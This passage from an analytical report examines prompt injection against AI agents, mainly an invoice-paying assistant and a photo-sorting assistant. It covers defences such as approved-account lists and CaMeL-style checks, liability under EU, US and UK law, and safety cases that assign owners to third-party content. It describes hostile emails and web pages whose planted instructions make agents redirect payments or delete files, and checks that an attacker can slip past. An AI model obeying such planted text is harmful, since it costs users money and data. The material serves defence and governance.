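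A check can give almost no protection. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model whether a topic is acceptable and tells it to answer "Yes." or a sentence beginning with "No". The program rejects the topic only if the reply starts with exactly "No", so it treats a lowercase "no" as approval. Many programs also rely on the prompt to enforce their requirements. Of the constraints on the request itself, 67% were only instructions to the model, which a planted instruction can contradict.

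Weng and colleagues then looked for gaps that an attacker could exploit or a model error could trigger. They grouped these into 60 mechanisms and got 38 to work in tests. A small code change that enforced the missing requirement stopped all 38. This is encouraging for the software company, which may be able to remove the worst risks without rebuilding its assistant around CaMeL. The study didn't cover commercial products, which may have better or worse checks than open-source projects.

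### The assumptions that remain

If the software company builds the invoice application this way, it can promise that a hostile email will not redirect a payment to an account the firm hasn't approved. This promise no longer depends on what strangers write, but it does depend on the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Who can discharge it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The request is honest | The firm, with help from the software company | The firm controls who can give the assistant orders; the application treats pasted text and other agents' reports as data |
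| The policies are correct | The software company for the rules, the firm for accounts and limits | Both review the rules, and the firm checks changes to its list |
| Tool descriptions are honest | The toolmakers, and the software company that selects the tools | Reviewed and fixed versions, signatures, and checks on what each tool actually returns |
| Labels show who could have written each item | The software company, with information from the firm | Anything that outsiders can edit counts as untrusted |
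| The interpreter and the checks work | The software company | Testing, and a language simple enough to analyse |

The last row is harder to achieve than it looks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features of full Python that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules.

Each of these assumptions concerns something a known party can control, unlike the assumption that content is clean. The provider hardly appears in the table because the guarantee is meant to hold even when the model is fooled. A better model would still help by extracting amounts correctly and finishing more of the work.

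The promise does not cover whether an approved supplier's invoice is accurate. The firm can match invoices to orders, and its sales agreement gives it a claim against a supplier that overcharges. The approved list also needs maintenance, because suppliers do change banks and usually announce it by email. If an employee copies a thief's account number into the list from a fake version of such an email, the application will pay the thief without breaking its contract. To prevent that, someone at the firm has to call the supplier on a number the firm already has.

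## Who bears the loss in law when the attacker cannot be made to pay?

Suppose nobody calls the supplier, or the software company never built a list of approved accounts, and the firm's money goes to a thief. The thief owes it back, but the firm will probably never learn who the thief is. None of the firm's agreements mentions planted instructions. A court or a statute can still make someone else pay, because a legal duty to pay can arise without an agreement or fault.

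*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three policies for harm caused by AI agents: ordinary tort liability, immunity for companies that accept audits and disclosure, and schemes that compensate victims without proof of fault. Existing law has elements of tort liability and no-fault compensation, and which of these helps a victim depends largely on what the victim has lost.

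A consumer in the EU asks a desktop assistant to sort a folder of family photographs using the advice on a web page. The page contains a hidden instruction to delete the folder. The assistant deletes it, and there is no backup.

### Deleted photographs

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they took every care. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). An assistant already on sale by then stays under the 1985 law, which does not mention data, unless an update later changes the assistant substantially.

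According to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an AI provider counts as a manufacturer, and software is a product even when customers only reach it over the internet. Information is not a product, so the web page carrying the attack falls outside the Directive.

The consumer can claim from the software company that made the assistant. If the model was a defective component that made the assistant defective, the consumer can also claim from the model's provider, and either company can be liable for the whole sum. The provider is not liable if it proves that the defect lay in the assistant's design, for instance because the software company gave the model a delete function with no way to undo deletions.

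Under Article 13 of the Directive, a company's liability stays the same even if a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A hostile web page therefore does not excuse any company if the assistant was defective, whereas the invoice assistant's contracts excused the supplier of every component when the attack came by email.

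The hard part is proving that the product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, and courts must consider foreseeable use, connected products and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. The maker's best argument is that nobody is entitled to expect a language model to resist every planted instruction, because none does and the NCSC says so publicly. But people can expect safety from the whole product, including the ordinary software around the model. That software can move files to a recoverable bin before deleting them, whatever the model has read. A court could find the assistant defective for lacking that step without deciding how well models should resist injection. The consumer would still have to show that the public can reasonably expect such protection, because the existence of a better product is not enough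 to prove a defect. A warning to check the assistant's work would not protect the maker from liability, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

The consumer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult for someone with an empty folder and no access to the model. The Directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, or if the consumer shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the consumer shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

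The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. That defence would be weak here, since Greshake and colleagues described this kind of attack in 2023. The defect is that the assistant will delete files on a stranger's instruction. The attacker's particular wording is only one way to exploit it, so the defence would still be weak if the company could not have known that wording. A company that controls its software's updates also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, if an update or the lack of a necessary one caused it.

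A court may reduce the award if the consumer was also at fault, for example by failing to install a security update. Clicking "yes" when the assistant asked for permission might also count as fault. But the Directive treats foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of normal use, and a maker would find it hard to call such a click unforeseeable when most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

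### Losses that the Directive leaves out

The invoice firm gets nothing from these rules because only natural persons can claim. The recitals also exclude purely financial loss, so a consumer whose bank account the thief had emptied would get nothing either.

| Loss caused by a hijacked assistant | Covered by the Directive | Other law that may help |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer's photographs, with no backup | Yes, if the assistant was defective | Consumer law on faulty digital goods |
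| A consumer's savings, paid to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial | Payment rules |
| A consumer's private messages, sent to a stranger | No, because a leak does not destroy data | Data protection law |
| A firm's customer records, deleted | No, because the data are professional | The firm's agreement with the software company |
| A firm's money, paid to a thief | No, because the victim is a firm and the loss is financial | Agreements, national tort law and payment rules |

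The Directive covers only some of the losses that self-employed people suffer. If a defective product destroys a laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life, the Directive covers the laptop but not any files used for both, because the legislators wanted to avoid too many lawsuits.

When personal data leaks, the General Data Protection Regulation lets the people affected claim compensation from whoever handled it unlawfully. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that an organisation is not excused just because hackers caused the damage. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event that led to it. A software company whose assistant forwarded a customer's messages to a stranger would therefore have to justify its security measures.

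### Safety rules without compensation

The EU also regulates how companies build AI. The rule in its AI Act that comes closest to covering prompt injection is Article 15(5), which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Planted instructions fit that description well, but neither example is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Ranking job applicants is on the list, so the maker of a program that does this would have to deal with CVs containing hidden text. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

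The Act defines the "provider" as whoever puts the AI system on the market, which for the recruitment program is the software company that built it. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties for it. Suppliers of models and other components must agree in writing to give that company the information and technical access it needs to comply. The Act therefore requires two of the parties to make an agreement about the system's safety, but leaves them to settle who pays when an attack succeeds.

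Since August 2025, companies that supply general-purpose models have had a separate duty to tell integrators what a model can and cannot do. For models that pose systemic risks, they must also carry out adversarial testing, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack. These duties do not require a company to guarantee that its model will ignore a hostile email, but its test results could help a victim show what the company knew.

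The Cyber Resilience Act covers a wider range of software. From December 2027, makers of products with digital elements must ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, make them secure by default and handle new vulnerabilities throughout a support period. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. The Act would normally cover a desktop assistant and the remote processing it needs to work, but generally not a service that customers use only through a browser. If prompt injection counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, it is hard to see how any agent that reads the web could strictly comply. Regulators will probably have to judge makers by the overall protection they provide, since the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment.

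Neither Act gives victims a right to compensation, and the Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI. But under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the photo assistant's maker had ignored the Cyber Resilience Act, the consumer would have a much easier case.

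### A crime that everyone expects

In the United States, the firm would probably have to allege negligence, meaning that someone owed it a duty of reasonable care, broke that duty and caused the loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a core dispute over AI agents is whether companies should pay only when they are negligent or should be strictly liable for whatever their agents do. It adds that several companies may share responsibility for the same harm.

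A defendant will naturally blame the thief. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of common law that American courts often follow, limits this defence. Under section 448, a third person's crime relieves a careless defendant of liability unless the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the carelessness might give someone an opportunity for such a crime. Under section 449, the crime does not protect the defendant if its likelihood is one of the hazards that make the conduct negligent.

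Providers and integrators can hardly claim that planted instructions were unforeseeable, since the providers' own documents warn of them. But foreseeability alone doesn't make a company negligent. Under section 449, the firm still has to identify something that a reasonable company would have done differently.

Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for negligence in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the loss and L its size. In the earlier example, the firm faced a 10% annual chance of losing $20,000. If a list of approved accounts reduced that chance to 1%, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.09 × $20,000 = $1,800 a year. An integrator that left out the list to save $300 per customer would fail the test. The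 model's provider is harder to fault, because its training and filters may already be as good as anyone knows how to make them. Negligence law therefore tends to put the loss on the integrator.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reports that many scholars doubt that existing law can hold developers and deployers liable, because AI is opaque and unpredictable. He calls this outlook technological exceptionalism. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that persistent agents create long, branching causal chains that will be hard to trace under tort law. These doubts seem less serious for the invoice assistant. Nobody may be able to explain why the model obeyed that line, but the firm has the email and the payment log, and a court can see that the application had no check without understanding the model.

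A bigger obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which many US courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly where the parties could have dealt with the risk in a contract. One exception is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 employees of UPMC, a medical group, and criminals used some of it to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that UPMC had a duty to take reasonable care of the data, that the hackers' crime did not remove this duty, and that the employees could sue even though their losses were financial. But UPMC had required its employees to hand over their data. A model's provider has usually had no dealings with the invoice firm, so a court might well find that the provider owed the firm no such duty.

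Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as a way to govern the most capable models, and presents tort law mainly as a way to control serious risks of physical injury. Tort law is better suited to that purpose than to cases of stolen payments.

No published court decision appears to have settled who pays when planted text hijacks an agent, and the nearest cases concern other questions. On 5 August 2026 an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents broke a federal hacking law by entering customers' accounts. Those agents were acting for their users. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court let discrimination claims proceed against a company that supplied AI screening tools, on the theory that it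 acted as the employers' agent. The ruling came on an early challenge and did not decide whether the company was liable, but Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* considers the case significant because it suggests that a vendor can be liable alongside its customers.

### How far a disclaimer reaches

The liability cap in Anthropic's consumer terms would have no effect on a claim for the deleted photographs. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability to the injured person by contract, and national laws cannot cap it either. For losses outside the Directive, EU consumers can challenge a standard term that, contrary to good faith, creates a significant imbalance against them.

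Companies have more freedom to limit their liability to one another. American courts usually enforce these limits, although many refuse to apply them to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. If the firm's agreement with the software company limits the software company's liability to a year's fees, the firm will probably recover no more than that.

The provider's liability cap doesn't ordinarily bind the firm, because the firm never signed the agreement that contains it. But without an agreement, the firm has no contract claim against the provider, and the economic loss rule may bar a negligence claim. The software company can also protect the provider by writing the provider's limits into its own terms with customers.

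Even where a victim can ignore a disclaimer, the companies can shift the loss between themselves. If the consumer recovers the value of the photographs from the provider, the provider might use an indemnity clause to recover that amount from the software company. The Directive mostly leaves claims between companies to national law, but it specifically allows a small software maker to agree with a company that uses its component that the company won't seek reimbursement from the software maker.

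The unpaid supplier is also a victim. Paying a thief does not normally settle a debt, so the firm may have to pay the bill twice. In 2018 an American appeals court considered a similar fraud, in which a hacker took over a car dealer's email account and sent a buyer false payment instructions for 20 vehicles. The court sent the case back for trial on whether each side had taken reasonable care, reasoning that the loss should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the fraud. On that approach, a supplier that left its mailbox unprotected could bear some of the loss, and so could a firm that let an assistant change account numbers without a phone call to confirm them.

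### Who authorised the payment?

Statutes on electronic payments assign losses when nobody can catch the thief. In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen means of access, and Regulation Z sets a $50 limit for credit cards. The bank usually bears the rest, even if it was not careless. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) discusses these rules for purchases by AI agents. The rules protect a consumer from a hijacked agent only if the agent's payment was unauthorised.

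Under Regulation E, consumers who give someone their card or password are normally responsible for what that person does with it, even if the person exceeds their instructions. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this to agents, so if a consumer has given an agent credentials, the agent's transfers would be presumed authorised. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe.

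Consumers can argue that the regulation's rule about shared passwords doesn't apply, because it concerns giving access to a *person*, and software isn't one. They could also say that the thief initiated the transfer and merely used the agent as a tool. The bank could reply that the company running the agent is a person, and that the thief never held the password. A consumer who benefits from the transaction has a weaker case. If a hostile page gets an agent to buy running shoes and the user knowingly keeps them, a court may treat the user as having approved the purchase afterwards, under a doctrine known as ratification.

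Regulation E does not protect the invoice firm. Business transfers in the US fall largely under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the firm agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm generally bears the loss even when none of its staff authorised the payment. The assistant would presumably pass the bank's checks, because the firm set it up to do so.

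European law has a similar difficulty. Ashurst explains that under the current rules, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. Osborne Clarke expects disputes about whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. The firm in our example never agreed to pay the thief, but it did tell the assistant to pay that week's bills, and it may have agreed with its bank that orders from the assistant would count as its own. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) uses almost the same example, an agent with a standing instruction to pay supplier invoices, and calls the problem an authorised agent producing an unauthorised outcome.

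The EU has nearly finished replacing these rules. The Council adopted the new package on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote, so it is not yet law (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation's measures would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *Ue*). According to the recitals in the agreed text, which the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated in April, a payer may authorise a payment "on manipulated premises", and refunds can no longer be limited to unauthorised payments. But the recitals rule out a refund for every fraud, because of the cost and because customers might become less careful. Consumers would get their money back if a thief impersonated their bank, but not if the thief impersonated a supplier. The rules may treat businesses less generously because businesses are better able to assess the risk.

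One of the new rules could prevent the theft instead of allocating the loss. Banks must check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. A supplier's name with a thief's account number should trigger the warning. But businesses that send payments through automated channels may opt out, or agree that the bank will make the payment despite certain results of the check. If a business doesn't opt out, the warning may still go to the assistant that the email has just hijacked. For the warning to work in that case, the software company would have to make its ordinary code stop the payment whenever the bank reports a mismatch.

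Britain already requires banks to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a payment themselves. The scheme covers consumers and very small businesses, which could include the invoice firm. Freshfields (2026) suggests it as an analogy for fraud involving agents. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) objects that the law is written for cases where a human is deceived, and here the thief deceives only the software. The payment may count as authorised although the consumer made no real judgement about it, and then payment law, consumer law and product liability might all fail to cover the loss. Pinsent Masons thinks Britain will probably need to extend the scheme to agents hijacked by prompt injection. In July 2026 the UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation* asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for payments by agents.

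A record of approval also affects the outcome. Goodwin advises companies to record what a consumer reviewed and authorised, and when. OpenAI's Wallet, with its scan before each purchase, would produce much of that evidence and make it harder for a user to dispute a manipulated purchase that they had approved. But under the EU's new text, a record of strong authentication is not necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment.

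Under the same package, online platforms where a fraud began must in certain cases reimburse banks that have refunded the victims, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. A marketplace that left a known fraudulent listing online might therefore have to pay. But the platform owes nothing unless the bank has refunded the customer, and no refund may be due if a hijacked agent's payment counts as authorised.

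## How can a safety case assign an owner to third-party content?

The software company and the firm can write a safety case for the invoice assistant to decide beforehand who has to prevent a loss, whereas courts and payment rules decide who bears it afterwards. They would have to argue, with evidence, that the assistant is safe enough to pay this firm's bills from this inbox, and name an owner for every condition in the argument. Engineers in other industries already have ways to deal with conditions that a supplier can't control.

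### Threats and assumptions

Common Criteria (2022), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products (ISO/IEC 15408), separates threats from assumptions. A threat is a harmful action that someone or something takes against an asset, such as a hacker copying files from a company's network. The product, its operating environment or both together must counter the threat. An assumption is a condition that the product needs its environment to meet, for example that users are trained or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network.

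Evaluators accept assumptions as true without testing them, so the standard allows assumptions only about the product's environment, not the product itself. For each threat, the product's documentation must set at least one objective stating what the product or its environment will do about that threat.

Planted instructions fit the definition of a threat because the thief takes a harmful action (redirecting a payment) against an asset (the firm's money). But emails are also part of the model's environment, so a provider might try to list "third-party content contains no hostile instructions" as an assumption. Evaluators would then take it as true, and a model that obeyed every planted instruction could pass the evaluation. A buyer would learn of the danger only by reading the list of assumptions and working out what would follow if that one were false.

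The standard offers some protection against this, since an evaluation can help detect unrealistic assumptions, which may then become unacceptable. "No untrusted network" is a realistic assumption for a machine in a locked room because its administrator can comply with it, but nobody can comply with an assumption about what strangers will send to a public address. The same assumption would be reasonable for the assistant that reads only the firm's own manual.

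The software company could also overlook the threat. When evaluators cannot get enough evidence about a third-party component, Common Criteria places it in the environment, with an objective that it works as intended. A provider's model might well be treated this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both intend their models not to follow planted instructions, so this objective would assume the absence of the failure that most needs examining.

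Under the standard, countering a threat can mean eliminating it, making an attack less likely to succeed, or limiting the attack's effects. The standard gives insurance as one example of limiting effects. A safety case can therefore list hostile email as a threat without anyone having to promise that the model will always resist it.

### Parts for an unknown vehicle

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle, and the carmaker must establish that those assumptions hold. The chip maker Microchip tells customers that the system integrator must verify and fulfil all of Microchip's assumptions of use. A model's provider is in a similar position, since it doesn't know whether an integrator will connect the model to a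 bank account or a recipe site.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* that the standard lists the information such a part needs but gives no guidance on how to record and check the assumptions systematically. They propose two kinds of assume-guarantee contract. "Strong" contracts state what must hold in every system that uses the part, and "weak" ones describe behaviour that depends on the particular system. They try the contracts on software that moves the lifting arms of two construction machines to a preset position.

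A strong contract for a model might require the application to label every tool result as tool output. A weak one might give an attack success rate for applications that keep extended thinking and the provider's filter on. The software company can check both conditions in its own code. It can't check that strangers' emails contain no attacks, so a model whose contract assumed this would fail the check, and the company would have to add protection or choose another model.

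Large systems often need several safety cases that depend on one another. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* treats each one as a module with a list of the claims it supports, the context in which it supports them, and the claims it relies on from other modules. If one module relies on a claim that another supports, the teams record a contract between the two. They must also check that both modules are based on the same conditions of use.

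Kelly describes a European railway standard with separate types of safety case for a generic product, for a class of applications and for one specific application. These correspond well to the three parties here. The provider would write a case for the model, the software company would write one for an invoice application that any firm could buy, and the firm would write one for its own installation, with its own inbox, suppliers and spending limits. Kelly is sceptical of component vendors' claims about the safety of a whole system. A provider's system card can supply evidence for the firm's case but can't replace it.

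### Published safety cases for AI

AI safety cases have mostly dealt with other dangers. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), sets out how to argue that a model's hacking abilities pose an acceptable risk, using tasks that stand in for real attacks. Google DeepMind has published a case that its models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of their own. A model could satisfy both cases and still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, because doing so takes neither hacking skill nor a hidden aim. No published safety case for a frontier model appears to name an owner for third-party content.

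A company would need to describe its system clearly before its safety case could assign an owner to third-party content. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's paper for not providing a model of the system. Readers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The company applied its case to "internal deployment" without fully explaining which teams would use the model or for what. Without those details, nobody can list whose text will reach the model.

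*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system that combines several vendors' parts, which leaves blind spots where the parts meet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case in terms of a given operational context. In established practice, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers maintain the case until they retire the system. So a case that a provider writes once, before release, can't cover an inbox that a customer connects a year later.

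*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the most relevant proposal. Because models end up as components in other people's systems, it recommends that providers supply "safety application conditions" with each model, setting out the assumptions behind the provider's safety claims and the resulting obligations for integrators. Providers would also supply reliability data and test results for an identified configuration. Its authors knew of no safety case arguing that a model is so well aligned that it could do no harm in any deployment.

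Such conditions would help only if an integrator could meet them. For example, the software company could meet the condition "Do not let the model's output alone authorise a payment", because it controls its payment code.

### Official guidance on agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from agencies in Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The agencies name indirect prompt injection as a danger and divide their advice by audience:

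- Developers should rank the instructions a model receives and design agents to consider how far they can trust each source.
- Developers and vendors should validate inputs and filter them for injections.
- Vendors and operators should model the threats, restrict what agents can do, and define legal accountability and ownership of the risk.

The guidance doesn't specify who the owner should be. A vendor and an operator could each follow it and name the other.

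One of its scenarios resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems, and an attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because the agent took every action under its own identity. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. A firm that followed this advice would have to approve most payments itself or keep the automatic ones small.

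*Parallax* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has classified agent hijacking through indirect prompt injection as a core threat. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also helped build the Gray Swan benchmark. This supports listing planted instructions as a threat, but it does not settle which party must counter them.

David C of Britain's NCSC expects security teams and risk owners to manage the remaining risk through design, construction and operation. Citing a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, he says that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't have the right to spend the firm's money, because the stranger doesn't.

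### A fragment for the invoice assistant

A safety case for the assistant has to connect what its software can enforce to what happens to the money. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) makes this connection explicit. It describes a system that runs an agent's tool call only after checking a proof that the call complies with agreed rules. Under stated conditions, the rules hold whatever the agent requests, and so whatever it has read. But the proof concerns the system's records, and safety concerns the world:

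ρ(*w*, *s*) ∧ C(*s*) ⟹ Safe(*w*)

Here *w* is the state of the world and *s* is the state of the records. The relation ρ holds if the records describe the world correctly, and C holds if the records comply with the rules. For the invoice assistant, C could mean that every payment went to an account on the approved list, and Safe could mean that no payment went to a thief. Software can enforce C, but to support ρ, someone has to check that each account on the list belongs to the supplier.

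*Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives four ways to deal with a condition. Someone can prove it from other conditions, a named party can commit to maintaining it, tests and monitoring can reduce the risk that it fails, or the parties can accept that risk. They can combine these, for instance by monitoring a condition that a supplier has promised to maintain.

Suppose the top claim is that the assistant pays only what this firm owes, and only to accounts its suppliers control, except for losses of up to $2,000 a month that the firm has accepted. The safety case might contain the following claims.

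| Claim | Owner | Evidence | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the version the provider tested, with the same settings | Provider's head of model security | Test results for that configuration and a commitment to announce changes | A new model, changed settings or an attack that beats the published rate |
| The application pays only listed accounts, and only bills that match an order or fit under a monthly cap | Software company's lead engineer | Code review, and tests with a dummy model that always proposes a theft | A change to the payment code |
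| Nothing an outsider writes can alter the list, the orders or the cap | Software company's lead engineer | A record of every program and person able to edit them | A new connector or permission |
| Listed accounts belong to the named suppliers, and orders are genuine | Firm's finance manager | A log of calls to numbers already on file, and delivery records | A change without a call, or a supplier reporting a missing payment |
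| Residual assumption: bills without an order are honest | Firm's owner, who accepts the risk | None, but the application caps these bills at $2,000 a month | A false bill, or a request to raise the cap |

The case treats a hostile email as a threat and counters it with the second, third and fourth claims, so none of the claims assumes that all emails are clean. The case still makes a narrower assumption about small bills, with a maximum loss of $24,000 a year. A full case would leave other assumptions in place, such as that whoever answers the supplier's phone is honest.

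The owners are people in particular jobs because someone has to receive the warning and have the authority to stop payments. David C notes that attackers probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. Several refused payments in a day should therefore also reopen the case, even though the application worked as intended.

The top claim hardly depends on the provider's claim. But if the firm also claimed that the assistant never reveals confidential email, which a list of accounts does not protect, it would have to rely much more on the model's attack success rate or restrict what the assistant can read.

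### A new model and a new connector

If the provider replaces the model, its test results no longer apply and the first claim fails. The payment rules still hold, because the software company tested them with a dummy model that always tried to steal. The company would have to check that the new model extracts amounts correctly, but it wouldn't have to repeat its argument about payments. Kelly gives this as a reason for dividing a safety case into modules, since a change inside one module doesn't have to affect the others as long as that module still satisfies its contract.

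An application that relied on the model's resistance to attack would lose its main evidence with every update. The integrator might not notice, because a changed setting can matter as much as a new model, as it did when Anthropic tested Opus 5 with thinking switched off. The provider's commitment to announce changes is therefore an important part of the evidence.

Now suppose the software company adds a connector to a portal where suppliers can update their own bank details, and the connector copies any changes to the approved list. The unchanged payment code still pays only listed accounts. But a thief who takes over a supplier's login can now put an account on the list, so the third and fourth claims fail, which makes the top claim fail too. A connector that only reads the firm's calendar would not affect the payment claims, but it would give a hijacked assistant more private information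 to leak.

The case can also go out of date without any change to the software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* gives the example of a hotel booking. A record that the hotel issued a confirmation stays true after the hotel cancels, but a record that the hotel is still holding the room becomes false. An entry on the approved list can become false in the same way, because a supplier can close its account. The finance manager therefore has to check old entries from time to time as well as new ones.

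### Failures between the parts

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that many accidents happen while every component works as designed, because the designers overlooked how the components would interact. A safety case divided by component could miss these accidents. Suppose a firm has no order matching but requires its owner to approve any payment above $5,000. The dishonest supplier who is owed $940 sends a bill for $9,400 and offers to accept two instalments of $4,700. The model reads the bill correctly, and the application applies the rule correctly to each payment. Neither payment triggers a request for the owner's approval, and the firm overpays by $8,460.

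Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses people want to avoid. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back, then ask when each command would be unsafe. If they asked when it would be unsafe to pay without approval, they would have a good chance of noticing that the rule ignores the total owed to a supplier. They might also notice that the owner's approval screen takes its figures from the same email the model read, so the owner has no independent information.

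The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call traditional component-level analysis insufficient for agents and recommend STPA. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company. It sets the system boundary at the edge of the company and studies the models the company uses internally, so a customer's inbox lies outside that boundary. But the same procedures would work for a specific deployment, given that deployment's details.

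The objection is sound, but the parties can still use contracts. They can use STPA to find the claims that a safety case needs, then record in contracts who has to support each one. Kelly stresses that safety is not a "sum of parts" property and wants at least one part of the safety case to deal with interactions. For the invoice assistant, the software company should own that part because it chose which components to connect.

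### Gaps between owners

A table of shared responsibilities can look complete even when each side is relying on the other. The provider might assume that the software company restricts dangerous tools, while the software company assumes that the model resists dangerous instructions. Kelly warns of safety objectives "falling down the cracks" in this way.

Kelly's notation helps to expose such gaps. If one module depends on a claim that another supports, the first module's writers mark the claim as an "away goal" and name the other module. A reviewer can follow each away goal until it reaches evidence or an accepted risk. If the trail leads to a module that doesn't support the claim, or back to where it started, nobody has dealt with the claim. In this example, the provider's claim would lead to the software company's module and back to the provider's.

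A chain of safeguards can leave a similar gap at its start. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes passing an agent's plan through three layers, where each layer's guarantee satisfies the next layer's assumption and holds with a stated probability. If each layer worked 99% of the time, given that the earlier ones had worked, all three would work about 97% of the time. But that figure depends on the first layer's assumption about its environment, which no earlier layer can guarantee. If the first layer assumes that content is clean, the whole chain depends on the third parties who supply that content.

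### Owners who cannot control the risk

The parties may also assign a risk to whoever has the least power to refuse it. Anthropic's consumer terms already make users responsible for inputs they may never have seen. Official guidance can have a similar effect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts", a standard few small firms could meet for a language model.

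A better rule is to assign each assumption to whoever can best control it. That party should be able to make the assumption more likely to hold, notice when it fails, and respond in time at a reasonable cost. The provider can retrain the model and sees attacks on many customers. The software company can restrict payments in code, and the firm can call its suppliers. The appeals court in the case of the car dealer's hacked email account reasoned in much the same way about who should bear the loss.

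The rule can give an unclear answer, because the party with the most control may not be the one that can act most easily. Making the model more resistant would protect every customer, but a single firm might be able to remove most of its own risk with a short list of accounts. The parties can sensibly assign both tasks, as long as neither owner does less because of the other's work.

A safety case can't force anyone to take ownership of third-party content. If the provider refuses to make any commitment about the model's behaviour, the software company has to design its application as though the model might propose any payment. If the software company won't do that either, the firm shouldn't record its acceptance of the terms as a safeguard, because a clause that makes it responsible for all inputs isn't evidence that the inputs are safe. The firm would then own the whole risk, and its remaining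 control would be to keep the assistant disconnected from its bank account.
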